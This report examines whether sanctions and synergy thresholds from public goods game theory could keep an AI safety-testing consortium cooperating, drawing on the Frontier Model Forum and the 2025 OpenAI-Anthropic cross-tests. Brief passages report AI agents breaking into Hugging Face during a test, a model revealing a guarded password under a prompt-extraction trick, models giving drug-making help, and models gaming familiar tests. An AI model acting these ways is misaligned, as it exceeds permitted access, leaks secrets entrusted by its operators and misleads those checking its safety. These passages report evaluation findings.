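# Sanctions against free riders in an AI safety-testing consortium: does a synergy threshold predict whether cooperation lasts?

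## What would a safety-testing consortium share, and how could a member defect?

A safety-testing consortium is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) developers that agree to pool the work of checking their models for danger. A model is the trained system behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Members might share test questions, specialist staff, computing power, early access to one another's models, and their findings. As of December 2026, no consortium does all of this. The closest are the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023, and a standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are still planning.

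Several firms now pay separately to answer much the same questions about much the same kind of system, and pooling their tests would reduce this duplication. But a member that contributes little can still read the results, and if enough members do this, there will be nothing left to share. Economists call such a member a free rider, and the problem is older than AI. Researchers have used mathematical models to study when penalties will keep would-be free riders contributing. One result is that penalties work only if the pooled effort yields enough. The point at which they begin to work is called the synergy threshold.

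### What there is to share

Developers do much of their safety testing before they release a model, and a good part of it concerns what the model *can* do, whether or not it would do so unprompted. The Frontier Model Forum calls a procedure a "frontier capability assessment" if it looks for abilities that could raise risks to public safety, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of the day.) *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony by the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026), lists the methods that testers need for cyber risks. They include automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that software can score) and exercises run by human experts. Testers also try out agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. In red-teaming, they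 try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. Uplift studies compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

Test suites are the easiest of these things to pool, because a copy costs almost nothing. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, uses 322 questions with photographs and micrographs to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can now use the test. Another of the fund's grantees wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

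Test suites become less useful over time, though. Meserole told the subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, with so many models scoring well that the results were no longer very informative. Anthropic's Mythos model had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark. A suite also becomes less reliable if its questions get into a model's training data, since the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. So an excellent test that a developer donated two years ago does not count as its contribution for this year. The pool keeps needing new tests, which is part of what makes it resemble the games that theorists study, where players decide repeatedly whether to contribute.

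Staff and computing power are scarcer. Few people know both virology and how to attack a language model, and those who do already work at the firms that would lend them out. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an American body should test the most powerful systems before release. According to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), he thinks the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract good technical people and pay for large-scale testing.

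Access to unreleased models is probably the most valuable contribution a member can make, and the most awkward. Testers who first see a model on its release day can only find problems that the public is already exposed to. But a developer that lets a rival's red team test an unreleased model also shows that rival its upcoming product.

Members could also share incident reports, which describe what went wrong and how. According to 李's Chinese-language news article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents recently broke into the open-source repository Hugging Face during a safety test. A frank report embarrasses the firm that writes it and may cause it legal trouble, while most of the benefit goes to other firms, which can then avoid the same mistake. Of everything on the list, incident reports may have the widest gap between the harm to the firm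 that shares them and the benefit to the group.

### How a member could defect

Here, a member defects when it takes the shared benefit without making the agreed contribution. Open refusal is the least likely form, because a firm that wanted to keep its seat and save effort would more plausibly supply something other than what the other members expected. The table pairs each form of defection with an innocent event that the other members could easily mistake for it.

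| Agreed contribution | How a member defects | An innocent event that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | Hands over old, easy tests and keeps the good ones, or trains its own model on everybody's questions | The newest tests contain details too hazardous to circulate |
| Red-team staff | Sends weak testers, or whoever it can spare | Its best people are dealing with an emergency |
| Computing power | Delivers its quota late, when the tests no longer need it | A shortage of chips |
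| Access to unreleased models | Offers a middling model and withholds the strongest | The strongest model finished training after the test had begun |
| An agreed test before each release | Releases the model without the test | Two departments misread the schedule |
| Incident reports and findings | Reports late, or uses others' findings and never adds any | It needed months to understand the incident, or it found nothing |

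Some of these defections are much easier to see than others. If a consortium has fixed a test date and a member releases its model the week before, everyone knows. But nobody outside a company can be sure which of its models is the strongest, and even red-teamers disagree about how good a red team is. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Other consortium members would see more than outsiders do, but it isn't obvious that they would see enough to detect the less visible defections.

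Legitimate secrecy makes defection harder to identify. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted experts only, and some that a developer should keep to itself. The restrictions are justified because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen is itself dangerous. But a member could also cite them to withhold results it simply doesn't want to share.

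A member that contributes nothing has not necessarily broken an agreement. The Forum names its four founding firms (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) among the supporters of the AI Safety Fund, but not Amazon or Meta, which joined the Forum in May 2024, after the fund had started. Amazon and Meta can presumably use the tests that the fund paid for, but this is defection only if they had promised it money, and nothing suggests that they had. A consortium that wanted to punish free riders would first have to write down what each member owes, precisely enough that others could notice a shortfall.

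### The free-rider problem as a game

Theorists usually study the problem through the public goods game. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who contributed nothing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers can each contribute $1 million worth of testing, and that every $1 million contributed produces $3 million in benefits, split equally among the five. If all of them contribute, each receives $3 million, a net gain of $2 million. If one holds back, each developer's share falls to $2.4 million. The four contributors then gain $1.4 million each, while the one that held back keeps the full $2.4 million. Holding back is the better choice for a developer whatever the others do, because it gets back only $600,000 of every $1 million it contributes. If all five reason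 this way, none of them contributes and the consortium produces no benefits.

The synergy factor is the total benefit to the group from one unit of contribution, which is three in this example. A group can have a lot to gain from pooling and still fail to cooperate, as the five developers do.

A sanction makes holding back less worthwhile, but it also burdens the members that impose it. A developer that suspects another of sending weak testers has to spend staff time building a case. If it makes the accusation in public, it invites one in return, and customers may well take the dispute for marketing. If it persuades the others to suspend the offender, every remaining member loses that firm's testers, models and incident reports. A joint decision to shut out a competitor may also raise antitrust questions. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance even on what security information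 AI firms may share with each other, which is a much milder step.

Punishing a defector burdens the member who does it, while every member benefits from a better-behaved consortium, so each would prefer that another member do the punishing. The members could fund a joint body to do it instead, but each could then try to avoid paying its share.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023. In June 2026 it had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. The Forum develops guidance on safety practice, supports research and provides a channel for sharing confidential information. Its working group on biological risk meets every two months, and it has published many briefs on subjects such as danger thresholds and third-party assessment. The Forum has managed the AI Safety Fund directly since the institute that used to run it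 announced in 2025 that the institute was closing. The fund gave about $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

The Forum's information-sharing agreement is the part of its work most relevant to pooled testing. The agreement, signed in March 2025, includes all six member firms and is voluntary, as Meserole told Congress. It covers weaknesses in models, such as tricks for getting past safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and signs of dangerous capabilities. One reported use concerns adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one against the owner's terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, describes the three companies exchanging information through the Forum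 to detect such attempts. This is cooperation between rivals, but not a hard test of it, because each of the three loses money to copying and has its own reasons to help catch the copiers.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria, a firm must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have safety review processes that may delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. The criteria don't specify how much money or other support a member must contribute, and they set no penalty for a member that stops taking part. The 2025 annual report lists a board seat for each of the six firms, so a board deciding whether to discipline one of them would include that firm's representative.

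The sums are small for companies of this size. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Its work so far consists of guidance, grants and information exchange, and does not include joint testing of members' unreleased models. A firm saves very little by free-riding on the Forum, so the Forum's survival is weak evidence about what would happen in a consortium that required substantial contributions.

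Other pools have been proposed. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have said little publicly about the second body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke the same day in favour of industry-wide coordination, so that there would be "enough time to do this safely".

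Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the talks to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the group without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

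The three firms used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, as their model. According to the Cato Institute (2026), FINRA and its predecessors relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations, and discipline or expel members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervised this work and kept authority over the most important decisions. Thomas (2026) included federal supervision when proposing the AI version in April, and Hassabis's essay still included it in July, but the plan no longer did by September. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised the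 president against the idea.

The authority's reported functions are fairly specific. In 李's account of The Information's reporting, it would:

- support third-party testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- accredit outside auditors.

The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. A US government centre already does some of this work, but part of the group doubted that the centre had the resources for the work ahead. If the authority ran tests with members' money, staff and models, it would be a consortium in the full sense, and a member could free-ride on it in every way the table lists. If it only wrote standards and accredited auditors, each developer would still pay for its own tests, and there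 would be less to free-ride on.

Membership was undecided too. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to come under the first round of assessments, although they might later if their models became capable enough. Some smaller rivals distrust the whole enterprise. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under cover of safety. As for what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. By early December 2026 the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a list of members. (A separate White House accord, under which six companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, is also voluntary, as Stan (2026),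 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports.)

The people designing a safety-testing consortium will have to decide whether to give it penalties, and how heavy to make them. If the synergy threshold applies to such a group, they could estimate what pooled testing is worth and compare that with the threshold to learn whether sanctions can hold the group together. Whether it applies is uncertain, because the threshold comes from evolutionary models, not from studies of firms. In those models, large numbers of simple players meet in groups, usually at random and without recognising one another, and players copy whichever strategy earns more. An AI consortium would have perhaps three to ten members, who would know one another and expect to deal with one another for years.

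## Where does the synergy threshold come from?

The synergy threshold comes from comparing what a member earns by contributing with what the same member would earn by holding back. Take a group of N members in which n of the others contribute one unit each. If the remaining member contributes too, the pool holds n + 1 units, the game multiplies them by the synergy factor r, and every member receives r(n + 1)/N. The contributor has paid one unit, so it keeps r(n + 1)/N − 1. If it had held back it would have kept rn/N. Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves

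r/N − 1

The number of other contributors cancels out, so a contributor gets back r/N of each unit it puts in. It therefore gains from its own contribution only if r is greater than N. The five developers in the earlier example had a synergy factor of three, but they would need one above five to gain from their own contributions.

Pooling benefits the group as a whole when r exceeds 1, so the free-rider problem arises when r is between 1 and N. In *Refundable Deposits* (2026), a paper on games with a fixed number of rounds, a member that defects for one round saves 1 − r/N, and full cooperation gives each member r − 1 per round.

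Adami and Hintze (2017), in *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, solved a small model in which players stand in a line and each forms a group of three with its two neighbours. In the arrangement with the highest total payoff, the line switched from defection to cooperation at a synergy factor of r = 1. When each player acted on its own payoff, the switch came at r = 3, the size of the group. Adami and Hintze thought cooperation in nature was unlikely ever to produce a synergy factor as large as the group, which is why theorists looked for ways to lower the threshold.

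One way to lower the threshold is to share earnings. Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons*, had players pool some or all of their net earnings and split the pool equally. In groups of five, the threshold fell from 5 to 3 when players pooled half, and to 1 when they pooled everything, because a player could then no longer earn more than the others in its group. Rival AI companies will not split their profits, though, so a consortium would probably have to rely on penalties.

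### Adding a fine

The later papers take their version of punishment from *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010). Each player either contributes or defects, and separately either punishes defectors or leaves them alone. A contributor who punishes is a "moralist", and a defector who punishes other defectors is an "immoralist". Immoralists lose payoff both when they punish and when others punish them. They usually die out early, so they matter little in what follows.

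Every punisher takes a fixed sum from every defector in its group, and pays a fixed sum of its own each time. The fine β is what a defector loses if all N − 1 other members punish it, so each punisher takes β/(N − 1). If only a share ρ of the others punish, the defector loses βρ. Defecting is now less attractive by that amount, and the difference between contributing and defecting becomes r/N − 1 + βρ. Contributing pays when

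r > N(1 − βρ)

Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, derived this condition, and they did so again in a longer treatment, *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012). (Both papers write k + 1 for the size of the group. The 2012 paper also has a misprint in one of its payoff equations, where the fine grows with the number of defectors in the group. It should grow with the number of punishers, as it does in the 2010 paper and in the later steps of the 2012 derivation.)

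In the example of the five developers, suppose β is 0.8, so that a defector loses $800,000 if all four of the others punish it, or $200,000 for each one that does. Without sanctions, a developer that contributes $1 million ends up $400,000 worse off than if it had held back. Two punishers cancel that difference, and three make contributing the better choice by $200,000. This matches the formula, which gives a threshold of 3 when half of the others punish and 2 when three quarters do.

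Solving the condition for ρ gives the share of punishers a group needs. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) show that a population in which everybody contributes stays that way only if the share of punishers exceeds (1 − r/N)/β. One of their cases has groups of five and a fairly light fine (β = 0.4 in the notation used here). The required share is 75% at r = 3.5 and 35% at r = 4.3. It reaches 100% at r = 3, and below r = 3 a fine of this size cannot sustain cooperation even if everyone imposes it.

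The condition does not include γ, the cost of punishing, because it compares a defector with a member who contributes but leaves the punishing to others. The formula also takes ρ as given and does not explain why anyone would punish.

### The simulations

Before 2010, the usual view was that punishment could not sustain cooperation in a well-mixed population, where every player is equally likely to meet every other. Helbing and colleagues explained that contributors who don't punish do better than those who do, called moralists, and so crowd out the players who protect them from defectors. In their own model moralists could win, but only because players interacted with fixed neighbours. Hintze and Adami tested whether a high enough synergy factor would let moralists win without fixed neighbours.

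Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players in groups of five. Each player inherited a probability of contributing and a probability of punishing, both of which began at one half. After every round, the program replaced 2% of the players with copies of others, favouring those with high payoffs, with a small chance of a random change to each probability. A run lasted 500,000 rounds. Hintze and Adami then picked a player from the end of the run, traced its ancestry back to the start, and averaged the two probabilities along that line once they had settled. They repeated this for fines and costs from 0 to 1.

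| Synergy factor | What evolved in groups of five |
|---|---|
| 3 | Defection almost everywhere |
| 3.5 | Some cooperation, where fines were heavy and punishing was very cheap |
| 4 | Players contributed about 80% of the time where fines were heavy and punishing was cheap, and much less elsewhere |
| 4.5 | Players contributed more than half the time for most fines and costs |
| 5 | Cooperation for almost all settings, including light fines that were expensive to impose |

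The last row matches the algebra. With five members and r = 5, a contributor gets its whole unit back, so even a weak sanction makes contributing better than free riding.

In a sharper test in the 2012 paper, Hintze and Adami fixed the probability of punishing so that it could not evolve, set β to 0.8, and looked for the value of r at which players contributed half the time. The formula predicts thresholds of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 as the probability of punishing rises from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and the simulated thresholds matched within the margin of error. For groups of nine, the paper reports a threshold of 10 − 8ρ, where the formula gives 9 − 7.2ρ. This is presumably another slip, because Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods*, plotted runs for groups of nine and found the transition where the formula puts it. In 2020, Hintze and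 colleagues confirmed the value of 5 for unpunished groups of five, with 100 runs at each setting. All of these simulations use the payoffs from which the formula was derived, so they are good evidence for the algebra and the averaging behind it, but no evidence that companies behave like the players.

When punishment could evolve, sanctions lowered the threshold much less than they would have if everyone punished. With a fine of 0.8, universal punishment would lower the threshold for a group of five from 5 to 1, but players did not evolve to punish that often. At r = 4, with a punishment cost of 0.2, they contributed about 70% of the time and punished about 20% of the time. For a punishing share of 20%, the formula gives a threshold of 4.2, close to the simulated switch at about 4.15.

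The players punished so little because few contributors are left to do the punishing when nearly everyone defects, and punishers have no one to punish when nearly everyone contributes. In the first case, the remaining contributors would have to punish almost everybody they met. In the second, punishers earn the same as other contributors, so the tendency to punish drifts at random, averaging about one half across runs. If it drifts low, the threshold rises again and defectors can return. Hintze and Adami therefore expected populations near the threshold to swing between mostly defecting and mostly contributing. Adami, Schossau and Hintze concluded that punishment plays a significant role only when the synergy factor is close to the critical value.

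A consortium could in principle do better than this by writing a duty to punish into its charter, which would keep ρ high by agreement. But that duty would make membership more burdensome, which changes the case for joining.

### Why there is no single threshold

Suppose that contributing and punishing come as a package: a member does both or neither. Let x be the share of the other members who have taken the package. A defector still loses βx in fines. But a contributor now has to punish the remaining 1 − x, which costs it γ(1 − x). Contributing pays when

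r > N(1 + γ − (β + γ)x)

This threshold depends on x. If everyone else has taken the package, there is nobody to punish, so the cost of punishing does not matter and the threshold is N(1 − β). If no one else has, nobody imposes fines, and the threshold is N(1 + γ) whatever the size of the fine. For groups of five with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, the threshold is 1 in the first case and 6 in the second, even though the rules and technology are the same.

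Theorists usually follow such a population with the replicator equation, a rule under which a strategy spreads in proportion to how much better it pays than the alternatives. Here the share of contributors changes at the rate

x(1 − x)[r/N − 1 − γ(1 − x) + βx]

The bracket is the advantage of contributing. It grows as x grows, so success feeds on itself, and so does failure. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, solve for the share at which the advantage is exactly zero, which in this notation is

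x* = (1 + γ − r/N)/(β + γ)

If more than x* of the population contributes and punishes at the outset, everyone ends up doing so; otherwise, everyone ends up defecting. Feng and colleagues calculate x* for groups of five with γ = 0.4. With a synergy factor of 2 and a fine of 0.2, x* is above 100%, so no starting share is high enough. Raising the fine to 1.2 lowers x* to 62.5%, while keeping the fine at 0.2 and raising the synergy factor to 4.8 lowers it to about 73%. With a synergy factor of 4 and a fine of 3.2, x* is about 17%, and a population that began with 20% contributors reached full cooperation.

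A heavier fine lowers x* but never brings it to zero while r is below N. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, explain why by considering a single punisher in a population of defectors. The defectors go almost entirely unpunished and earn nothing, while the punisher loses the net cost of its contribution and also pays to punish everyone it meets. Their main case has the same group size and synergy factor as the five developers. Even with a very low cost of punishing and a fine of 2, two and a half times the one used above, about a quarter of the population would have to start out as punishers.

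The synergy factor may also depend on how many contribute. A tenth company's incident reports could be worth more than the first company's, because patterns appear only when there are enough cases to compare. Wang and colleagues modelled this by letting r rise with the share of contributors. When r depended on the share in a player's own group, each contribution also raised the return on everyone else's, and the group needed fewer punishers. If the effect was strong enough, a population in which everyone contributed was stable without punishers. Universal defection was also stable, so the outcome still depended on the starting point.

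A population can settle in either of two states at the same value of r, so its state depends on its past. This is called hysteresis. Adami, Schossau and Hintze demonstrated it by slowly changing the synergy factor r during a simulation, in groups of five with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2. The population kept defecting until r rose to about 4.7, then kept cooperating until r fell back to about 4.2. At r = 4.5, the population could therefore consist of either contributors or defectors under identical rules and payoffs. The effect almost disappeared when they removed punishment.

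Hysteresis helps a consortium that is already working. The value of pooled tests could dip for a year, perhaps because newer models had made them outdated, without members gradually leaving. Hysteresis also means that a threat of punishment can work without anyone carrying it out. When nearly all members contribute, an occasional defector faces many possible punishers, each of whom has very little punishing to do.

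Hintze and Adami called punishment a "two-edged sword" because it can also protect defection. When few members contribute, the threshold for the package of contributing and punishing lies above N, so a member could refuse to join even though its contribution would return more to it than it put in. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, this happens whenever fewer than a fifth of the others have joined. The duty to punish causes this, since a member free to contribute without punishing would never face a threshold above N. In the slow-change simulation, where contributing and punishing could evolve separately, the population switched to cooperation at 4.7, later than 4.2 but earlier than the 5 it would have needed without sanctions. So punishment probably protects defection mainly in groups that require members to both contribute and punish.

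### An illustration with six members

The same payoffs also show what one member of a small consortium would gain or lose in a single round. This example uses six members, the current size of the Frontier Model Forum, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2 as in the simulations. The β and γ values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI companies.

Suppose that j of the other five contribute and punish, and the rest do neither. Each punisher takes 0.16 from each defector and pays 0.04 to do it. If the sixth member joins, it receives r(j + 1)/6, pays its unit, and spends 0.04 on each of the 5 − j defectors. If it stays out, it receives rj/6 and loses 0.16 to each of the j punishers. Joining is better when

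r/6 > 1.2 − 0.2j

The table gives the resulting thresholds. The last column shows what they would be if the sixth member could contribute without having to punish. Those values come from applying the earlier condition, r > N(1 − βρ), to a group of six.

| Others who contribute and punish | Threshold if the sixth must do both or neither | Threshold if it may contribute without punishing |
|---|---|---|
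| 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

Suppose again that a contribution is $1 million of testing and that r is 3. If four others join, the sixth firm nets $1.46 million by joining and $1.36 million by staying out. If three others join, it nets $920,000 by joining and $1.02 million by staying out. The two options differ by $100,000 in each case, and a firm could easily misjudge the value of a year's shared testing by more than that.

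If five firms are in, each sees four others and wants to stay, and the sixth wants to join. If only three are in, each sees two others and wants to leave, and no outside firm wants to join. If four are in, the two outside see four contributors and would gain by joining, but each of the four inside sees only three others and would gain by leaving, so the result depends on who moves first. A large population has no such ambiguous case, because one player more or less makes no difference to the share of contributors that anyone sees.

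If the consortium doubled the fine to 1.6, the sixth firm would need only two others to have joined, instead of four. Halving the cost of punishing would leave that number at four, which fits Hintze and colleagues' finding that the fine affects the threshold more than the cost does. Neither change would do much for the firm that has to join first. Halving the cost would lower its threshold from 7.2 to 6.6, and doubling the fine would not lower it at all.

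## How large is the synergy factor of shared safety testing?

The synergy factor, r, measures only what the members gain from each dollar of shared testing. A test that stops a model from helping somebody make a weapon may be worth far more to the public than to any AI company, but r includes that benefit only to the extent that the test spares the companies lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. So r could be low even for tests that almost everybody would want done.

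The cost of a contribution is also hard to determine, because it depends on why the firm wrote the test. A firm that has already written a test for its own use gives up very little by sharing a copy, so even a modest benefit to the others makes r large. If a firm writes a test specially for the pool, it bears the whole cost and r is much lower, even though the file may be identical. Some forms of pooling require almost nothing from each firm. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, suggested in July 2026 that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. The r of such a call could be very large even if the call achieved little.

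### Where the benefit comes from

The most obvious gain is that members avoid duplicating each other's work. If six firms would each have paid $1 million for the same test, one shared test replaces six, and r is 6. This is the most that a group of six can gain from avoiding duplication, and they reach it only if the test suits every member's models equally well.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early design for a consortium, partly to reduce duplication. It listed the six outside organisations publicly known to evaluate advanced models for large-scale risks in September 2023. Three worked on deception by models, and only one, the RAND Corporation, worked on biological risks. In the proposed consortium, developers and independent evaluators would decide which evaluations mattered most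 and delegate them to accredited evaluators. The consortium would also act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and regulators, so that they would not all have to deal with one another separately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues planned to collect comments, hold workshops and raise money before founding it, but the plan does not appear to have led to a working consortium.

A second developer's testers may also find problems that the first developer's testers miss. Musk made this argument at a conference in September 2026, according to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. He compared a developer to an author who can no longer see the mistakes in their own manuscript, and worried that models trained against familiar tests learn to pass them without becoming safer. He proposed that rivals test each other's models before release, each with its own tools.

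Common standards would make each test cheaper to run on the next firm's model and its results easier to compare. Members also gain when the others avoid accidents, because a disaster involving one company's model could bring regulation or a loss of public trust that hurts all of them. This shared benefit may be the largest part of r, and it is certainly the hardest to measure. As a hypothetical example, if $1 million of testing lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost each of six members $50 million, the expected benefit is $3 million and r is 3. If the testing lowers the chance by only a third of a point, r is 1. Nobody can tell those two reductions apart for an accident that has never happened. With the fine of 0.8 used earlier, the threshold for a sixth member runs from 1.2 to 6 depending on how many others punish, so the uncertainty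 about r is about as wide as the range of thresholds it must be compared with.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from testing each other

The best evidence on blind spots comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results at the same time, in August. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), how often they made things up, and whether they schemed, for example by deceiving the people in charge of them. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for cooperation with misuse, flattery of the user and self-preservation, among other things.

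Each side found weaknesses in the other's models. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers. Claude was slightly better than o3 at resisting users who contradicted the developer's instructions, but worse at resisting jailbreaks. In one test, OpenAI's testers told Opus 4 to guard a password and then tried to trick it into repeating its instructions. Opus 4 recognised the trick and said it would not comply, but still revealed the password. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including with detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

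The size of r depends on how much of this the developers didn't already know. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found in its models broadly matched its own research priorities, and that its internal tests had already shown similar strengths in its reasoning models. It credited Anthropic with some less conventional scenarios, on whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and spirituality and gratitude, which went beyond what OpenAI prioritised in its own testing. But the lessons it listed didn't include any serious flaw that it said it had missed. A company has obvious reasons not to admit to one, so this isn't proof that there was none. Still, the main benefit OpenAI described was confirmation of what it already knew, which is worth less than finding new problems.

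The exercise also showed that a test can be less useful to a company that didn't make it. OpenAI's red-teamers had found one set of prompts by working on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on Claude. Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, because the prompts targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If a test is less useful to the other members than to its maker, sharing it saves less than six firms' worth of work.

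OpenAI called the tests "straightforward to run" but gave no cost. It used its existing tools with few changes and reached Claude through the public interface, although both companies switched off some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. So the benefit per dollar may well have been high, but mainly because little was spent. Estimating r would require knowing how much staff time and computing power was used, which findings were new, and what each company changed because of them. OpenAI's report pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but the company had launched that model before the results came out and was already working on the relevant problems.

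Cooperation would be harder in a larger consortium. With only two members, a firm gains from its own contribution once r exceeds 2, and each firm could have stopped if the other had failed to deliver. The tests also came too late to prevent a bad release. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have tested only released models because they feared regulators' scrutiny. Other developers could read both reports without having tested anything, though a consortium could withhold its findings from firms that don't contribute. Companies do give away some safety work. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models.

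The two companies later tried to formalize the arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks in September 2026. The draft agreement was legally binding, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. It covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones, and each company promised not to keep the other's data. They then abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a second-hand account on an investment site, argues that a company is harmed immediately by revealing where its model breaks, while the safety benefit is spread thinly. If that was the reason, the private return was too low even for two firms running cheap tests. Antitrust concerns would explain the outcome equally well.

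### When contributions are not worth the same

The threshold formula assumes that each contribution adds the same amount, but members probably learn more from the first competent study of whether a model can help with virology than from the fifth. Other work is useful only if everyone takes part. This would be true of an agreement to test every model before release if one untested model could cause the accident that the testing was meant to prevent. As Adam Gleave said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, "we're only as safe as the least safe model".

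The table compares three hypothetical six-member consortia. Each contributor pays $1 million. When all six contribute, the benefits total $20 million in each consortium, so r is about 3.3.

| Number who contribute | Total benefit if every contribution adds the same | Total benefit if early tests are worth more | Total benefit if all must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.3 million | $8 million | 0 |
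| 2 | $6.7 million | $13 million | 0 |
| 3 | $10 million | $16 million | 0 |
| 4 | $13.3 million | $18 million | 0 |
| 5 | $16.7 million | $19 million | 0 |
| 6 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |

Suppose five of the six firms have already paid and the sixth is deciding whether to contribute. If every contribution adds the same amount, the sixth firm gets back $560,000 of its $1 million, and a fine of $800,000 is more than enough to keep it in. If early tests are worth more, its contribution adds only $1 million to the total and it gets back about $170,000, so the same fine leaves it slightly better off defecting. The formula gives a threshold of 1.2 for this group when all the others punish. The average r over the six contributions is 3.3, well above that threshold, but the sixth contribution has an r of only 1. A consortium that based its fines on the average value of its testing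 would therefore set them too low.

If all six firms must take part, the sixth gets back $3.3 million for its $1 million, so it needs no threat. The difficulty is getting started, because no firm wants to pay first without being sure that the other five will follow. A guarantee, such as a rule that no one pays until everyone has signed, would help more at that stage than a fine.

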